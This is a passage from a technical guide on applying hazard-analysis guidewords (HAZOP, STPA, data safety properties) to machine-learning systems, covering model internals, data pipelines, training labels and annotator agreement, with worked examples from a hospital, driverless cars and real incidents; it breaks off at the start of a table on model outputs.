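The shared-word rule can also get the direction of cause wrong, because it treats the higher-level deviation as a possible main reason for the lower-level one. That fits a broken sensor that makes the vehicle lose its position, but a vehicle's behaviour in the water cannot cause a labelling mistake made before training. Qi and colleagues accept that experts may choose different words for the same problem, and that their approach works only in the ideal case where the words are identical.

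Their second proposal is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect uncertain events and a table gives the probability of each event for every combination of the events that point to it. To see how this works, suppose there is a 20% chance that the training set has many wrong labels. Suppose also that the model has a 50% chance of low accuracy if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. The overall chance of low accuracy is

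0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

If a test then reveals low accuracy, the chance that wrong labels are present rises from 20% to 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%.

These numbers are invented, and the final answer depends on them. If the chance of low accuracy without wrong labels were 2% instead of 10%, the answer would be about 86%. A team might then recheck every label, whereas with the original 10% it might look elsewhere.

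The probabilities in the HILLS network are illustrative as well. Qi and colleagues draw a fragment of the network with arrows from threats to causes and from causes to mitigations (safeguards). One threat can have a cause in the development process and another inside the model, and one mitigation can address two causes. For threats with no incoming arrows, they suggest setting the probability to 100%, which means assuming that an attack happens rather than estimating how likely it is.

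The fragment covers only security threats at the lifecycle and inner levels, so the team cannot use it to trace how a wrong label leads to an erratic trajectory. Qi and colleagues explain that the more abstract concepts at the higher level are hard to express as variables, and that the probability tables would be hard to fill in even if they were. They describe using such a network in practice as an open challenge.

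It may be easier to follow the system's own structure. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* traces misclassification through the vehicle's modules until the vehicle loses its safe distance, then makes that chain of events one path in a fault tree. The guideword can change from one module to the next without breaking the chain. For driverless trains, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) proposes "component fault and deficiency trees", which cover both broken parts and parts that work as designed but do not perform well enough. Analysts must still supply the causes in both approaches, and labelling will appear in the tree only if they include the development process.

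### Inside the model

HILLS treats each layer as a node if the model has up to five layers. For larger models such as YOLO, the team groups layers into blocks by function. The rows that Qi and colleagues publish all concern feature extraction.

| Deviation | Latent hazard | Cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPRECISE EXTRACTING | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use a deeper network |
| WRONG EXTRACTING | Wrong outputs | Wrong hyperparameter setting | Use explanation tools to locate the problem |
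| WRONG EXTRACTING | Wrong outputs | Unsuitable kernel size | Match the kernel size to the dataset size |
| WRONG EXTRACTING | "Dying ReLU" | Learning rate too large | Choose a suitable learning rate |
| WRONG EXTRACTING | Lost image information | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer | Choose another type of pooling, or check whether the layer is needed |

A *kernel* is a small window that the model slides across an image to detect patterns. A *pooling layer* shrinks the result by summarising each small patch. *Dying ReLU* is a training failure in which some units get stuck outputting zero and stop contributing.

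These are real problems, but the rows do not work like the rows for a pump, because nobody stated which features the block should extract. Without that standard, the team cannot judge the extraction itself. It can only observe that the model's final outputs are poor and look for a reason. The causes are mostly design choices, and "unsuitable" means little more than that another choice would have given better results. An experienced developer could use the table as a checklist for reviewing a design, but the guideword adds very little.

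The inner level also adds nothing to the chain that began with the docking cage. The labels affect the numbers inside every layer, but none of these rows lists wrong labels as a cause. Explanation tools might show which layers contributed most to classifying the cage as a barrel, but the remedy would still be to correct the labels and retrain the model.

For hardware faults, a deviation in a layer can be clearly defined by comparison with the same network without the faults. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) measures how much accuracy a network loses when hardware faults affect each layer in turn. Only a small subset of layers caused substantial losses, and their positions differed between networks. An engineer could use these results to decide which layers to protect, but not to find a layer that had learned the wrong thing, because the fault-free network contains the same mistake.

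Qi and colleagues do not require a team to go this deep. They assume that safeguards are easier to apply at the higher levels, and they let a team stop once it has found and dealt with all the hazards there. No team can know that it has found every hazard, but stopping early is usually sensible because the inner rows add little.

### Evidence and later work

The underwater study shows that a team can fill in worksheets at all three levels, and that the lifecycle level leads to questions about labelling and data poisoning that do not arise from the vehicle's run-time diagram. The study covers only the perception part of the vehicle, although the wider project also used a learned model to plan motion. It does not compare the method with another or report the number of hazards found or hours spent. A team using plain HAZOP could also have identified bad labels by repeatedly asking why YOLO might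 misclassify the dock.

The clearest successor, *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), drops the HAZOP format and starts from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. An STPA analyst asks whether harm could follow if a controller omits an action, takes one it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues an action for too long or too short a time. The paper also surveys 31 studies that applied STPA to learning systems. Only two modelled the development process as well as operation, and none analysed the inside of a learned model.

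The extended method, DeepSTPA, adds both levels and keeps WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE and PERTURBED as types of unsafe action. Its example is an automatic emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation, where it is rewarded for good actions. The brake doesn't learn from labelled pictures, so developers prepare the simulated environment instead of data. One unsafe action is INCOMPLETE REWARD FUNCTION DESIGN, in which the developer forgets to reward a secondary goal, so the brake never learns it.

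Some of the inner rows, such as the one for a kernel that is too large, have the same weakness as before. A row about the output layer is better founded. The brake's model estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and DeepSTPA lists a gap between the estimate and the true maximum as a deviation. The output layer has a stated intent because the designer defined the quantity it should estimate, though measuring the true value may be difficult.

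Qi, Dong and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA study of emergency braking. They rated their own method "comprehensive" at identifying hazards and causes, and ordinary STPA "partial". They did not have independent analysts try both methods, so this is weak evidence that the extra levels help analysts find more hazards and causes. They also rated DeepSTPA high on cost and difficulty, and ordinary STPA low on both.

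That effort could put teams off. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, observe that software developers rarely adopt even ordinary systematic hazard analysis, which is labour-intensive and depends on experienced safety engineers. They propose using large language models to automate part of a modified STPA, with people overseeing the critical steps.

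## Guidewords for data moving through a pipeline

HILLS treats data collection as one node and data preprocessing as another, which is too coarse to show how data goes wrong before it reaches a model. Suppose a hospital uses a learned model to warn nurses when a patient is getting worse. Bedside monitors measure pulse and temperature, and a network carries the readings to a server. One program converts the readings to common units and removes obvious errors, and another matches them to the patient's record. The server stores the record and delivers it to the model. A team can state the intent of each step, so it can study each one as a node.

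| Step | Design intent | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Record every patient's pulse and temperature | The monitor samples too rarely to catch a short drop in pulse |
| Transfer | Carry every reading to the server | A reading matches the code that marks the end of a file, so the server stops reading early |
| Transformation | Convert units and remove errors | The program discards unusual readings that were real |
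| Joining | Attach each reading to the right patient | Two patients with similar names end up sharing one record |
| Storage | Keep the record usable and in date | The record still holds a weight from last year |
| Delivery | Give the model a complete, current record | Another department's blood results arrive late, and the model runs without them |

The hospital is invented, but the types of failure come from version 3.7 of the *Data Safety Guidance*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network. A team could also try SHARD's five guidewords, and OMISSION and LATE would suit the transfer step well. But most failures in transformation and joining would fall under VALUE, for which SHARD has no further prompts. The Club's method in effect splits VALUE into smaller questions.

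### Properties in place of parameters

An ordinary HAZOP team applies guidewords to parameters such as flow, which are neither good nor bad in themselves. The Safety-Critical Systems Club applies them to *data properties*, which are qualities the data must keep for the system to operate safely, such as completeness and timeliness. Version 3.7 lists 23 properties. All of them are desirable, so the first guideword for each is LOSS.

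This gives the team an outline of a design intent even where nobody wrote one down, but the team still has to fill it in. For example, timeliness means that the data is "as up to date as required", so somebody must decide how recent the data has to be for its use. A pulse reading from ten minutes ago may be good enough for planning tomorrow's staffing but useless for an alarm.

Guidewords for data are older than the Club's guidance. In *Data Integrity*, a thesis on data in safety systems, Faulkner (2004) adapted functional failure analysis to cover failures of data as well as functions, and proposed a set of guidewords for it. Faulkner also considers how to define data along its supply chain and how to assign part of a system's safety requirements to the data.

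The following table gives six of the Club's properties with their guidewords. The examples are illustrative.

| Property | Meaning | Guidewords | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, MULTIPLE, INSUFFICIENT | PARTIAL LOSS: one ward's readings never reach the server |
| Timeliness | The data is current enough for its use | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS | PARTIAL LOSS: the pulse is current, but the blood results are from yesterday |
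| Accuracy | The data has enough detail for its use | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, MULTIPLE, INSUFFICIENT | INSUFFICIENT: a program rounds 37.6 °C and 38.4 °C to the same number |
| Format | Whoever needs the data can read it | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, MULTIPLE | MULTIPLE: some monitors write the day first and others the month |
| Consistency | All the data follows the same conventions, such as units | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, MULTIPLE, TOO EARLY, TOO LATE, LOSS OF SEQUENCE | TOO EARLY: the monitors switch to new units before the conversion program does |
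| Goldilocks | There is neither too much data nor too little | LOSS, PARTIAL LOSS, INCORRECT, TOO EARLY, TOO LATE, TOO MUCH, TOO LITTLE, SPURIOUS | TOO MUCH: a broken monitor floods the network and crowds out the others |

An appendix lists related words for each property, which can help a team that has run out of ideas. For timeliness, these include "latency", "lag" and "real-time".

The 2026 edition defines accuracy in two ways. Its glossary defines it as closeness to the true value, as most engineers would expect, but its table of properties keeps the older wording, "sufficient detail". Under the older wording, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high would count as accurate if it reported the temperature to three decimal places. A team should write down which meaning it is using.

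Timeliness has only two guidewords, presumably because losing it already means the data is late. Neither covers a wrong clock, which could make an old reading look new. The Safety-Critical Systems Club allows teams to add guidewords, and INCORRECT would be a sensible addition.

Some pairs, such as MULTIPLE COMPLETENESS, are also hard to interpret. The full table contains about 130 pairs, so a team that applied all of them to the six hospital steps would have to answer nearly 800 questions about one kind of data. The team would do better to start with the properties whose loss could hurt a patient. Timeliness is clearly one of these, while disposability (whether someone can permanently delete the data) probably matters more for privacy.

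### Why the Club added Goldilocks

The Goldilocks property first appeared in version 3.4, in which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2022) explains it with a fault on a high-speed data link between several safety-critical systems. One device on the link failed and began to transmit random noise. The receivers checked every message for errors, but their designers had expected only occasional errors. With noise filling the link, several messages a second passed the checks as valid. The Club describes the resulting behaviour as "potentially lethal".

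One common check attaches a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver recalculates it and compares the two. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so random noise will match about once in 65,536 attempts. At one garbled message a day, the receiver would accept a false one about every 180 years. At 200,000 a second, it would accept about three every second. These rates are invented, but they show that the same check can be excellent or useless depending on how much bad data arrives.

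The other reason for the new property came from a 2020 HAZOP that used the Club's own guidewords. The facilitator realised that the team had missed some failure modes, including system overload. The team had considered the system detecting and rejecting bad data, but had also missed what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time.

Pipelines often have this second problem. The hospital's program should discard a single impossible pulse reading. But if a loose sensor produces impossible readings all night, the program will discard them all, and by morning the model may still be using the previous evening's pulse to assess the patient.

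Version 3.4 also added the guideword INSUFFICIENT, and the only reason the Club gives is that it wanted to address "communication or messaging issues". The word overlaps with PARTIAL LOSS, but a team can usefully keep PARTIAL LOSS for data that existed and then disappeared, and use INSUFFICIENT for data that arrived intact but was never enough, such as one temperature reading a day for a patient in intensive care. By version 3.7 the Goldilocks row had also gained SPURIOUS, which suits noise that is mistaken for a message.

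The newest edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance*, version 4.0 (2026), is divided into three volumes but leaves the process substantially the same. It adds a 24th property, clarity, for cases where data is available but the people who need it don't know that it exists or where to find it. It also requires anyone claiming conformance to consider missing and hidden data, and to assess changes throughout the system's life.

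### What the guidance adds for AI

Version 3.7 has two appendices on AI. Appendix J, on AI and machine learning, covers training data, real-world and sensor data, coverage, diversity and the assurance of datasets. Appendix K, new in that edition, discusses the risks of AI and autonomy.

Some points in the main text are at least as useful for a pipeline. The Safety-Critical Systems Club observes that data is far easier to change than hardware or software, so a company can't revise its safety case every time an autonomous vehicle learns something while driving and has to allow for such changes in advance. The Club also considers explainability, the ability to explain what the data is for and how it affects the system, particularly important for learning systems. Its guidewords include LOSS OF SKILLS and LOSS OF TOOLING. In the hospital, LOSS OF SKILLS might mean that the only engineer who knew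 why the program ignores one type of monitor has left.

However, the guidance is deliberately limited in scope. In the notes to an earlier edition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club excluded most of the hazards identified in "very heavily data-driven systems" because they arise at the level of society, the whole system or the algorithm. A team can therefore use these guidewords to check the data that reaches the model, but needs other methods to check what the model does with it.

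### Choosing a safeguard

Once a team has identified a deviation, the Club's process assigns the data an assurance level from 1 to 4, based on how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. To judge likelihood, the team considers how directly an error leads to an accident, how heavily the system relies on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect and correct the error. Each answer gives a high, medium or low likelihood, and the team uses the lowest.

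The team uses the lowest because one good defence can be enough, even for data that the system relies on completely. The Safety-Critical Systems Club acknowledges that this may seem backwards. The team may count a defence only if it is already in place, however easy it would be to build.

The level then determines how strongly the Club recommends each safeguard. It recommends checksums, short numbers used to detect altered data, at level 2 and highly recommends them at levels 3 and 4. It recommends numbering messages in sequence even at level 1. The tables also match safeguards to properties, because a safeguard that protects one property may not protect another. A checksum can reveal an altered blood result, but not one that arrived six hours late.

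### The lost Covid-19 results

In early October 2020, the British government announced that its daily totals for England had left out 15,841 positive Covid-19 tests between 25 September and 2 October. By the end of that period, the earliest missing results were about a week late. Nobody had traced those people's contacts or asked the contacts to isolate.

According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, the results arrived in a plain text file with no limit on its length. Public Health England imported the file into an Excel template that used the old .xls format, then imported the spreadsheet into the national database. A sheet in that format holds at most 65,536 rows, and the import silently dropped any rows beyond that. A file of 70,000 rows, for example, would have lost 4,464. The remaining rows were correct, so checking them individually would not have revealed the problem.

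In a HAZOP, the node is the import into the template, and its intent is for every result in the file to reach the database. The row below follows the Club's account, except for the action, which is illustrative.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTIAL LOSS OF COMPLETENESS: some positive results do not reach the database | The file has more rows than the template can hold | Nobody traces the contacts; the virus may spread further and cost lives | None that adequately warned the staff | Compare the number of results in the file with the number that reach the database, and alert someone if they differ |

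PARTIAL LOSS leads the team to the deviation, but someone still has to think of the row limit. TOO MUCH, applied to the Goldilocks property, leads to the limit more directly because it prompts the team to ask how large a file the template can take. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2021) added this incident to its collection a year before it introduced Goldilocks, and version 3.7 still doesn't list Goldilocks among the properties lost. It lists integrity, completeness, timeliness, availability and fidelity (how well the data represents the real world). These are reasonable, but four of the five describe the result of the failure rather than prompt a question about file size. Choosing the right guideword is also much easier after the event.

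Counting the results would have caught the loss on the first day. Other safeguards would have done less:

- A checksum on the original file would have matched, because the file arrived intact and the loss came later.
- Sequence numbers would have shown a gap, but only when the next file arrived, because the missing rows were at the end.
- The newer .xlsx format would have raised the limit to 1,048,576 rows, with the same silent failure beyond it.

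Officials had already decided to replace the system, though the Club doesn't say whether the row limit was the reason. They had not yet replaced it, and an action recorded on a HAZOP worksheet gives no protection until someone carries it out.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the Club's likelihood rule. A lost row harms people only through a long chain of events, in which an untraced contact infects someone else and that person becomes seriously ill. The Club rates likelihood as low when every foreseen use of the data could cause harm only by "lengthy and indirect routes", and the lowest rating decides the result. A team following the table could therefore have rated this import as low likelihood, although the loss was certain once a file grew too long. The Club advises teams to adapt its method to their own systems, which would be wise for a pipeline that feeds many decisions.

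### Deviations that raise no error

Silent faults can last much longer than a week. In one case in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's collection, a misconfigured scanner at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center gave 206 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation over 18 months. In another, Washington State miscalculated prison sentences for 13 years after a software update and released more than 2,000 offenders early, although anyone could easily have checked the calculations.

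A learned model makes such faults harder to notice because it usually returns a prediction for any input in the right format. The team therefore has to ask whether each deviation would produce any visible sign that something is wrong.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two software teams used different units. In the hospital, suppose a new set of scales reports weight in pounds. A patient who weighs 70 kg now appears in the record as 154, which is a believable weight in kilograms, so a check for impossible values will accept it. The guideword LOSS OF CONSISTENCY should prompt reviewers to ask whether a unit could change. Sending the unit with the number is a better safeguard than a range check, provided the receiving program reads the unit. The hospital could also compare the average weight before and after equipment changes, since a jump from 75 to 165 across a whole ward would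 be easy to notice.

**LOSS OF TIMELINESS** covers data that was right when someone recorded it but is now out of date. In 2006, out-of-date airport charts led the crew of Comair Flight 5191 to attempt take-off from the wrong runway, and 49 people died. Timestamping each reading helps, as it did for the reactor's temperature readings, but the timestamp must show when the monitor took the reading. If the server instead timestamps each reading when forwarding it, it can send the same pulse reading all night and every copy will look new.

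Missing data can be just as hard to notice. After a software reset on the Cambrian railway lines in Wales in October 2017, trains stopped receiving data on temporary speed restrictions, some of which gave pedestrians time to get clear of level crossings. Six trains completed their journeys before the driver of a seventh noticed. A driver may see much the same display whether the restrictions are missing or the line has none. A regular message confirming that the list is current, even when the list is empty, would distinguish the two cases.

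**A default value.** Programs often fill a gap with a standard value, either because nobody replaced the initial setting or because no data was available. On a Qantas Boeing 737 in 2014, default settings recorded children as adults. The calculated weight and balance were wrong, and the aircraft exceeded its take-off safety speed by about 25 knots. The guideword here could be INCORRECT COMPLETENESS, meaning that every field in a record is filled in but some of the data is missing. A nurse will probably notice if the hospital's program replaces a missing pulse with 0, but if it uses the ward average of 75, the patient with the disconnected sensor will look healthy.

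The Club suggests adding a validity flag, an extra field that shows whether a value is real. The flag has to be right, and the next program has to handle it correctly. In 2016, a motion sensor on the Schiaparelli Mars lander reached the top of its range during the descent, and a flag marked the condition. Investigators found problems with how long the flag stayed on and how the guidance software handled it. The bad readings added up to a large error in the software's estimate of the lander's orientation. The software then calculated that the lander had already touched down and released the parachute too early.

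## Guidewords for training sets and labels

The hospital's pipeline handles patients' records one at a time, so a team can ask whether each record is complete and current. A training set needs further checks, because every item can be correct while the set as a whole is unsuitable. For example, if a carmaker trains a model to detect pedestrians using 100,000 sharp, accurately labelled pictures, all taken on summer afternoons, the model may fail at night.

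The team therefore needs parameters that describe the set as a whole. *Coverage* is whether the set includes the conditions in which the car will drive. *Balance* is how many examples the set has of each group, such as adults, children and wheelchair users. *Representativeness* is how closely the mix of examples resembles what the car will meet on the road.

Balance and representativeness can conflict. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, a representative set of 10,000 pedestrians includes only 50 wheelchair users, which may be too few for the model to learn from. The Safety-Critical Systems Club suggests artificial data as one way to add rare cases, but warns that this could make the model perform worse in ordinary conditions. The team therefore has to write down the mix it wants.

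Each label also has a *class*, such as "pedestrian", and usually a *position*. Annotators (the people who label the data) often mark the position by drawing a box around the object. If several annotators label the same picture, their *agreement* is a parameter too. The last parameter is the *separation* of training data from test data. If test pictures also appear in the training data, a model can pass the test by reproducing the labels it was trained on.

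### A guideword table

According to Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, HAZOP can help find coverage gaps and labelling errors. But they name only the guidewords NO, LESS and WRONG, and give only one example of a deviation, missing data on pedestrians at night.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) gives many more examples. It draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, and sorts the labelling problems into 18 types without using guidewords. Guiochet points out that there is no systematic method for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the choice of guidewords depends on the expertise of whoever makes it.

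The table below combines these sources. "Example" in the last column means that the source describes the problem, but the pairing with a guideword is illustrative.

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | NO | There are no pictures of pedestrians at night | Guideword and example: Abbaspour and colleagues |
| Coverage | LESS | There are few pictures of obstacles close to the car | Example: Abbaspour and colleagues |
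| Balance | MORE | Sunny scenes far outnumber rain and darkness | Example: Saeeda and colleagues |
| Balance | LESS | There are too few wheelchair users | Illustration |
| Representativeness | OTHER THAN | The pictures come from a country with different road signs | Illustration |
| Label class | NO | A pedestrian has no label | Illustration |
| Label class | WRONG | An annotator labels a van as a truck | Guideword: Qi and colleagues; example: Saeeda and colleagues |
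| Label class | PART OF | A list of classes written in the United States leaves out trams | Guideword: Qi and colleagues; example: Saeeda and colleagues |
| Label position | LESS | The box is smaller than the object | Example: Saeeda and colleagues |
| Label position | OTHER THAN | Two sensors are out of step, so one object appears in two places | Example: Saeeda and colleagues |
| Agreement | LESS | Annotators disagree about whether a pedestrian on a scooter is relevant | Example: Saeeda and colleagues |
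| Agreement | MORE | Annotators all accept a labelling tool's wrong suggestion | Example: Saeeda and colleagues |
| Separation | NO | Neighbouring frames from one video are in both the training and test sets | Example: Abbaspour and colleagues |
| Separation | LESS | Training and test pictures show the same streets in the same weather | Example: Abbaspour and colleagues |

MORE AGREEMENT can indicate a fault, even though agreement is normally a good sign. If a tool proposes the labels and the annotators approve them without looking, they will agree almost perfectly, and their agreement will be useless as a check on the labels.

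For label position, LESS is often more dangerous than MORE. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that underestimating an object's size causes problems for collision avoidance. Another mentioned clients who ask for accuracy within 10 pixels. That is 5% of the height of a pedestrian 200 pixels tall, but half the height of a distant one 20 pixels tall, so a team should state the tolerance relative to the object's size.

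Sources on separating data sets use "validation" in two ways. Abbaspour and colleagues use it for the data with which developers adjust a model's settings during training, while the Safety-Critical Systems Club uses it for the data with which someone independently checks the finished model. A worksheet that mentions "validation data" should specify which kind, because pictures used to adjust the model can't also provide an independent check. The Club also warns against using data from the same simulators or tools in both the training and validation sets, since different pictures can still have the same flaws.

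### One group's missing labels

Suppose the carmaker collects extra pictures of wheelchair users, who then make up 500 of the 10,000 pedestrians in its training set. The annotators miss 200 pedestrians, 150 of whom use wheelchairs.

| Group | Pedestrians | Unlabelled | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 50 | About 0.5% |
| All pedestrians | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

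A typical training program treats anything without a label as background, so the model is trained on 150 examples in which a person in a wheelchair is not a pedestrian. A test set with the same gap will hide the mistake, as with the mislabelled docking cage. The test will also record a false alarm whenever the model detects an unlabelled wheelchair user.

The overall figure of 2% does not show this. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed an expert who described annotation companies that aim for 95% accuracy and check it by hand. If the carmaker required labels on 95% of pedestrians, its annotators could label everyone except the 500 wheelchair users and still meet the target.

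A random spot check may not help much either. If a reviewer checks 100 pedestrians chosen at random, there is about a 22% chance that the sample will include none of the 150 unlabelled wheelchair users. If the reviewer instead checks 20 wheelchair users, the chance of finding no missing labels is less than one in a thousand. The reviewer has to find those 20 people by looking through the pictures, because searching the existing labels would find only people the annotators had already marked.

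The team should therefore apply LESS LABELS to each group separately. An illustrative row might read:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS LABELS for wheelchair users | The labelling tool often misses seated people, and annotators accept its output | The model fails to detect some wheelchair users, and the car may not brake for them | Overall label check, which the set passes | Search the pictures again for wheelchair users, add the missing labels and report miss rates by group |

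Dividing the data into groups soon produces too many combinations to study. The 500 wheelchair users may include only 20 at night and two at night in the rain. The team needs a way to decide which gaps matter most.

### Data hazard analysis

Carter, Chan, Vinegar and Rupert propose one in *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (2023), an issue of the Journal of System Safety. They work on the certification of aircraft software, where developers normally trace each piece of code to a detailed written requirement. A learned model has no such requirements for its parameters, so they want more assurance about the data.

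Their complaint about most existing techniques is that these compare the number of examples with an expected number, without considering what the examples have to do with safety. *Data hazard analysis* starts from the harm instead. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The analysts take the hazard assessment for the whole system, the requirements for the data and the plan for where to get it.
2. They list the features, attributes, classes and sources that they expect to influence the model.
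3. For each one, they ask how it could be missing or wrong, how that would affect the model and what hazard could follow.
4. The developers use the answers to decide which data to collect first.
5. After collection, the analysts check whether the data covers all the high-risk effects they identified.
6. If it does not, the developers can create artificial data or add a protective requirement elsewhere in the system. They report any remaining gaps to the certification authority.

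For step 3, Carter and colleagues use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure affects the level above. They accept that other techniques might suit the task better.

Suppose the carmaker's set is missing 5,000 planned motorway pictures and 150 labels for wheelchair users. Data hazard analysis would probably rank the labels first, even though far fewer of them are missing, because the car could hit a wheelchair user it fails to detect, while the set may already contain plenty of similar motorway scenes.

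That ranking is a matter of judgement. Carter and colleagues describe the method as qualitative and give no scoring scale, so severity has to come from the system's hazard assessment. Judging how much a missing attribute will affect the model is harder, because nobody can say in advance how many examples of wheelchair users it needs. Carter and colleagues keep statistical checks alongside the hazard analysis, which is sensible because a team that knows an attribute is important still has to check whether the set contains enough of it.

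The method has no guidewords of its own and uses them only in an example table borrowed from CV-HAZOP, a list of 1,469 entries on what can go wrong in computer vision. The table gives a location, a guideword, the consequences and the risk. Carter and colleagues say a further step would be to add the expected effect on the learned model, and eventually the probability of that effect. The example therefore leaves out the hardest part of the analysis, predicting what the model will learn from faulty data.

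Analysts can easily slip back into ranking problems by count, which can overlook rare but deadly ones. Saeeda and colleagues began with 64 kinds of labelling problem and removed those that came up three times or fewer in the interviews, which left 18. This is reasonable for describing common problems. However, when four industry experts reviewed the results, human fatigue and poor suggestions from labelling tools were among the problems that emerged as uncommon but important, and neither has its own entry among the 18.

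Doing the analysis before collecting data saves money because developers can avoid gathering the wrong data. However, the analysts can list only the attributes they think of. The Safety-Critical Systems Club adds that some dangerous situations may never occur while a company is collecting data, because engineers have worked to make them rare. The Club considers it crucial to have a process for extending the system after it encounters an unknown situation. The team would need to repeat the hazard analysis each time.

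### Requirements drawn from ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, published by the International Organization for Standardization. Abbaspour and colleagues take nine dataset properties from it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence is the same as the separation parameter in the guideword table, and temporality concerns whether the data has aged.

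The specification recommends a safety analysis at the requirements, design and implementation stages of a dataset's life. Abbaspour and colleagues assign HAZOP and STPA to requirements and design, and FMEA and fault trees to design and implementation. But annotators label the data during implementation, so a team that follows this scheme will finish its HAZOP before there are any labels to examine. The team could still find an ambiguous labelling rule in time to fix it, but it should return to the label guidewords once labelling has begun.

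The next step is to turn each property into a testable requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues give three examples, each of which leaves gaps that a guideword can help find.

- **The real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames.** A camera that records ten frames a second would collect these in under four minutes, on one street. LESS COVERAGE should lead the team to ask what the frames contain.
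- **The training and validation sets must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated.** A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. But the test counts images, so a picture with labels on three of its four pedestrians might pass. The carmaker's set could meet this requirement despite the 150 missing wheelchair users.
- **Pedestrians in the set may be at most 70% hidden.** A sample at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. This probably makes the labels more reliable, but it excludes a child who is just emerging from behind a parked van, when early detection would be especially useful.

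A better requirement for the carmaker would set a minimum share of labelled pedestrians for each group that the hazard analysis identifies.

It is hard to know how often real labels are wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed the published evidence for four real driving datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and DAIR-V2X. They rated the evidence for label accuracy as only partial for all four, because the publications gave no measured results from label audits. The labels may still be good, but a team using one of these datasets has to measure the error rate itself. The review covered nine entries in all, including simulators, tools and other studies. They found explicit evidence of independence in only one, a study of geographical overlap between training and test data.

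### When annotators disagree

WRONG LABEL applies only if somebody knows the right label. Saeeda and colleagues distinguish accuracy (whether a label matches a known truth) from consistency (whether different annotators would choose the same label). In one project they heard about, annotators had to mark "relevant" pedestrians, but the instructions did not define the term strictly, so it was unclear whether someone on a scooter counted. The answer depends on what the data is for, so a sharper picture would not have settled it.

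WRONG can therefore mean several things, and each calls for a different action. The remedies in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | What is wrong | Action |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator labels a van as a truck | The label contradicts a fact | Correct the label |
| The rule asks for the whole head, but the annotator marks only the face | The label breaks the rule | Correct the label and explain the rule |
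| The rule does not cover scooters | The rule is incomplete | Decide the question, then relabel the affected pictures |
| The rule excludes scooter riders, but the car must brake for them | The rule does not suit the system's purpose | Change the rule and relabel |
| A dark shape may or may not be a person | Nobody can tell from the picture | Mark it as uncertain, or check another sensor |

The guidewords from Qi and colleagues help distinguish these cases. PART OF fits the missing rule about scooters, since Qi and colleagues give "images without defined labels" as an example of an incomplete definition. INCAPABLE fits the dark shape. If the team records every case as WRONG LABEL, it may blame annotators for a gap in their instructions.

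More rules help only up to a point. One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Another reported that annotators often said they could do better if they knew what the data was supposed to train. Explaining the purpose might settle many cases that no rule covers, though annotators who understand it can still disagree.

Overall agreement can be a misleading measure of how consistently annotators apply a rare label. Suppose two annotators examine the same 1,000 pedestrians and each marks 50 as not relevant, but both mark only 25 of the same people. They agree on 95% of the set, but on only a third of the 75 pedestrians whom at least one of them marked as not relevant.

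*Cohen's kappa* is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance. If each annotator marks 95% of pedestrians as relevant at random, they will agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that would be possible:

(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.47 is much less reassuring than 95%. Saeeda and colleagues report a kappa of 0.8 for their interview coding and equate it with 80% agreement, but the two measures are different.

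A majority vote produces a single label for each pedestrian but discards any record of disagreement. If two of three annotators mark a scooter rider as not relevant, the model receives the same label as it would if all three had agreed. Keeping the individual votes lets the team find these cases and decide them according to the possible harm. A car that treats the rider as a pedestrian may brake unnecessarily and could be hit from behind, while one that treats the rider as irrelevant may not brake at all. The people responsible for the car's safety should make that choice and write it into the labelling rules, because an annotator looking at a single picture can't weigh those risks.

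## Guidewords for model outputs and confidence

To apply guidewords to a model's outputs, a team needs a ground truth to compare the outputs with, such as the pedestrians who were actually in the road. The method therefore misses outputs that are accurate but hazardous, and it is hard to apply to free text, which rarely has a single right answer.

### Three kinds of output

The parameters depend on the kind of model. A *classifier* picks a class for a whole input, as the spam filter does. An *object detector* such as YOLO assigns a box and a class to each object it finds. A *numerical predictor* estimates a quantity, such as the distance to the car in front or its speed. The deviations in this table are illustrative, and a dash marks a pair with no useful meaning.

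| Guideword | Classifier | Object detector | Numerical predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
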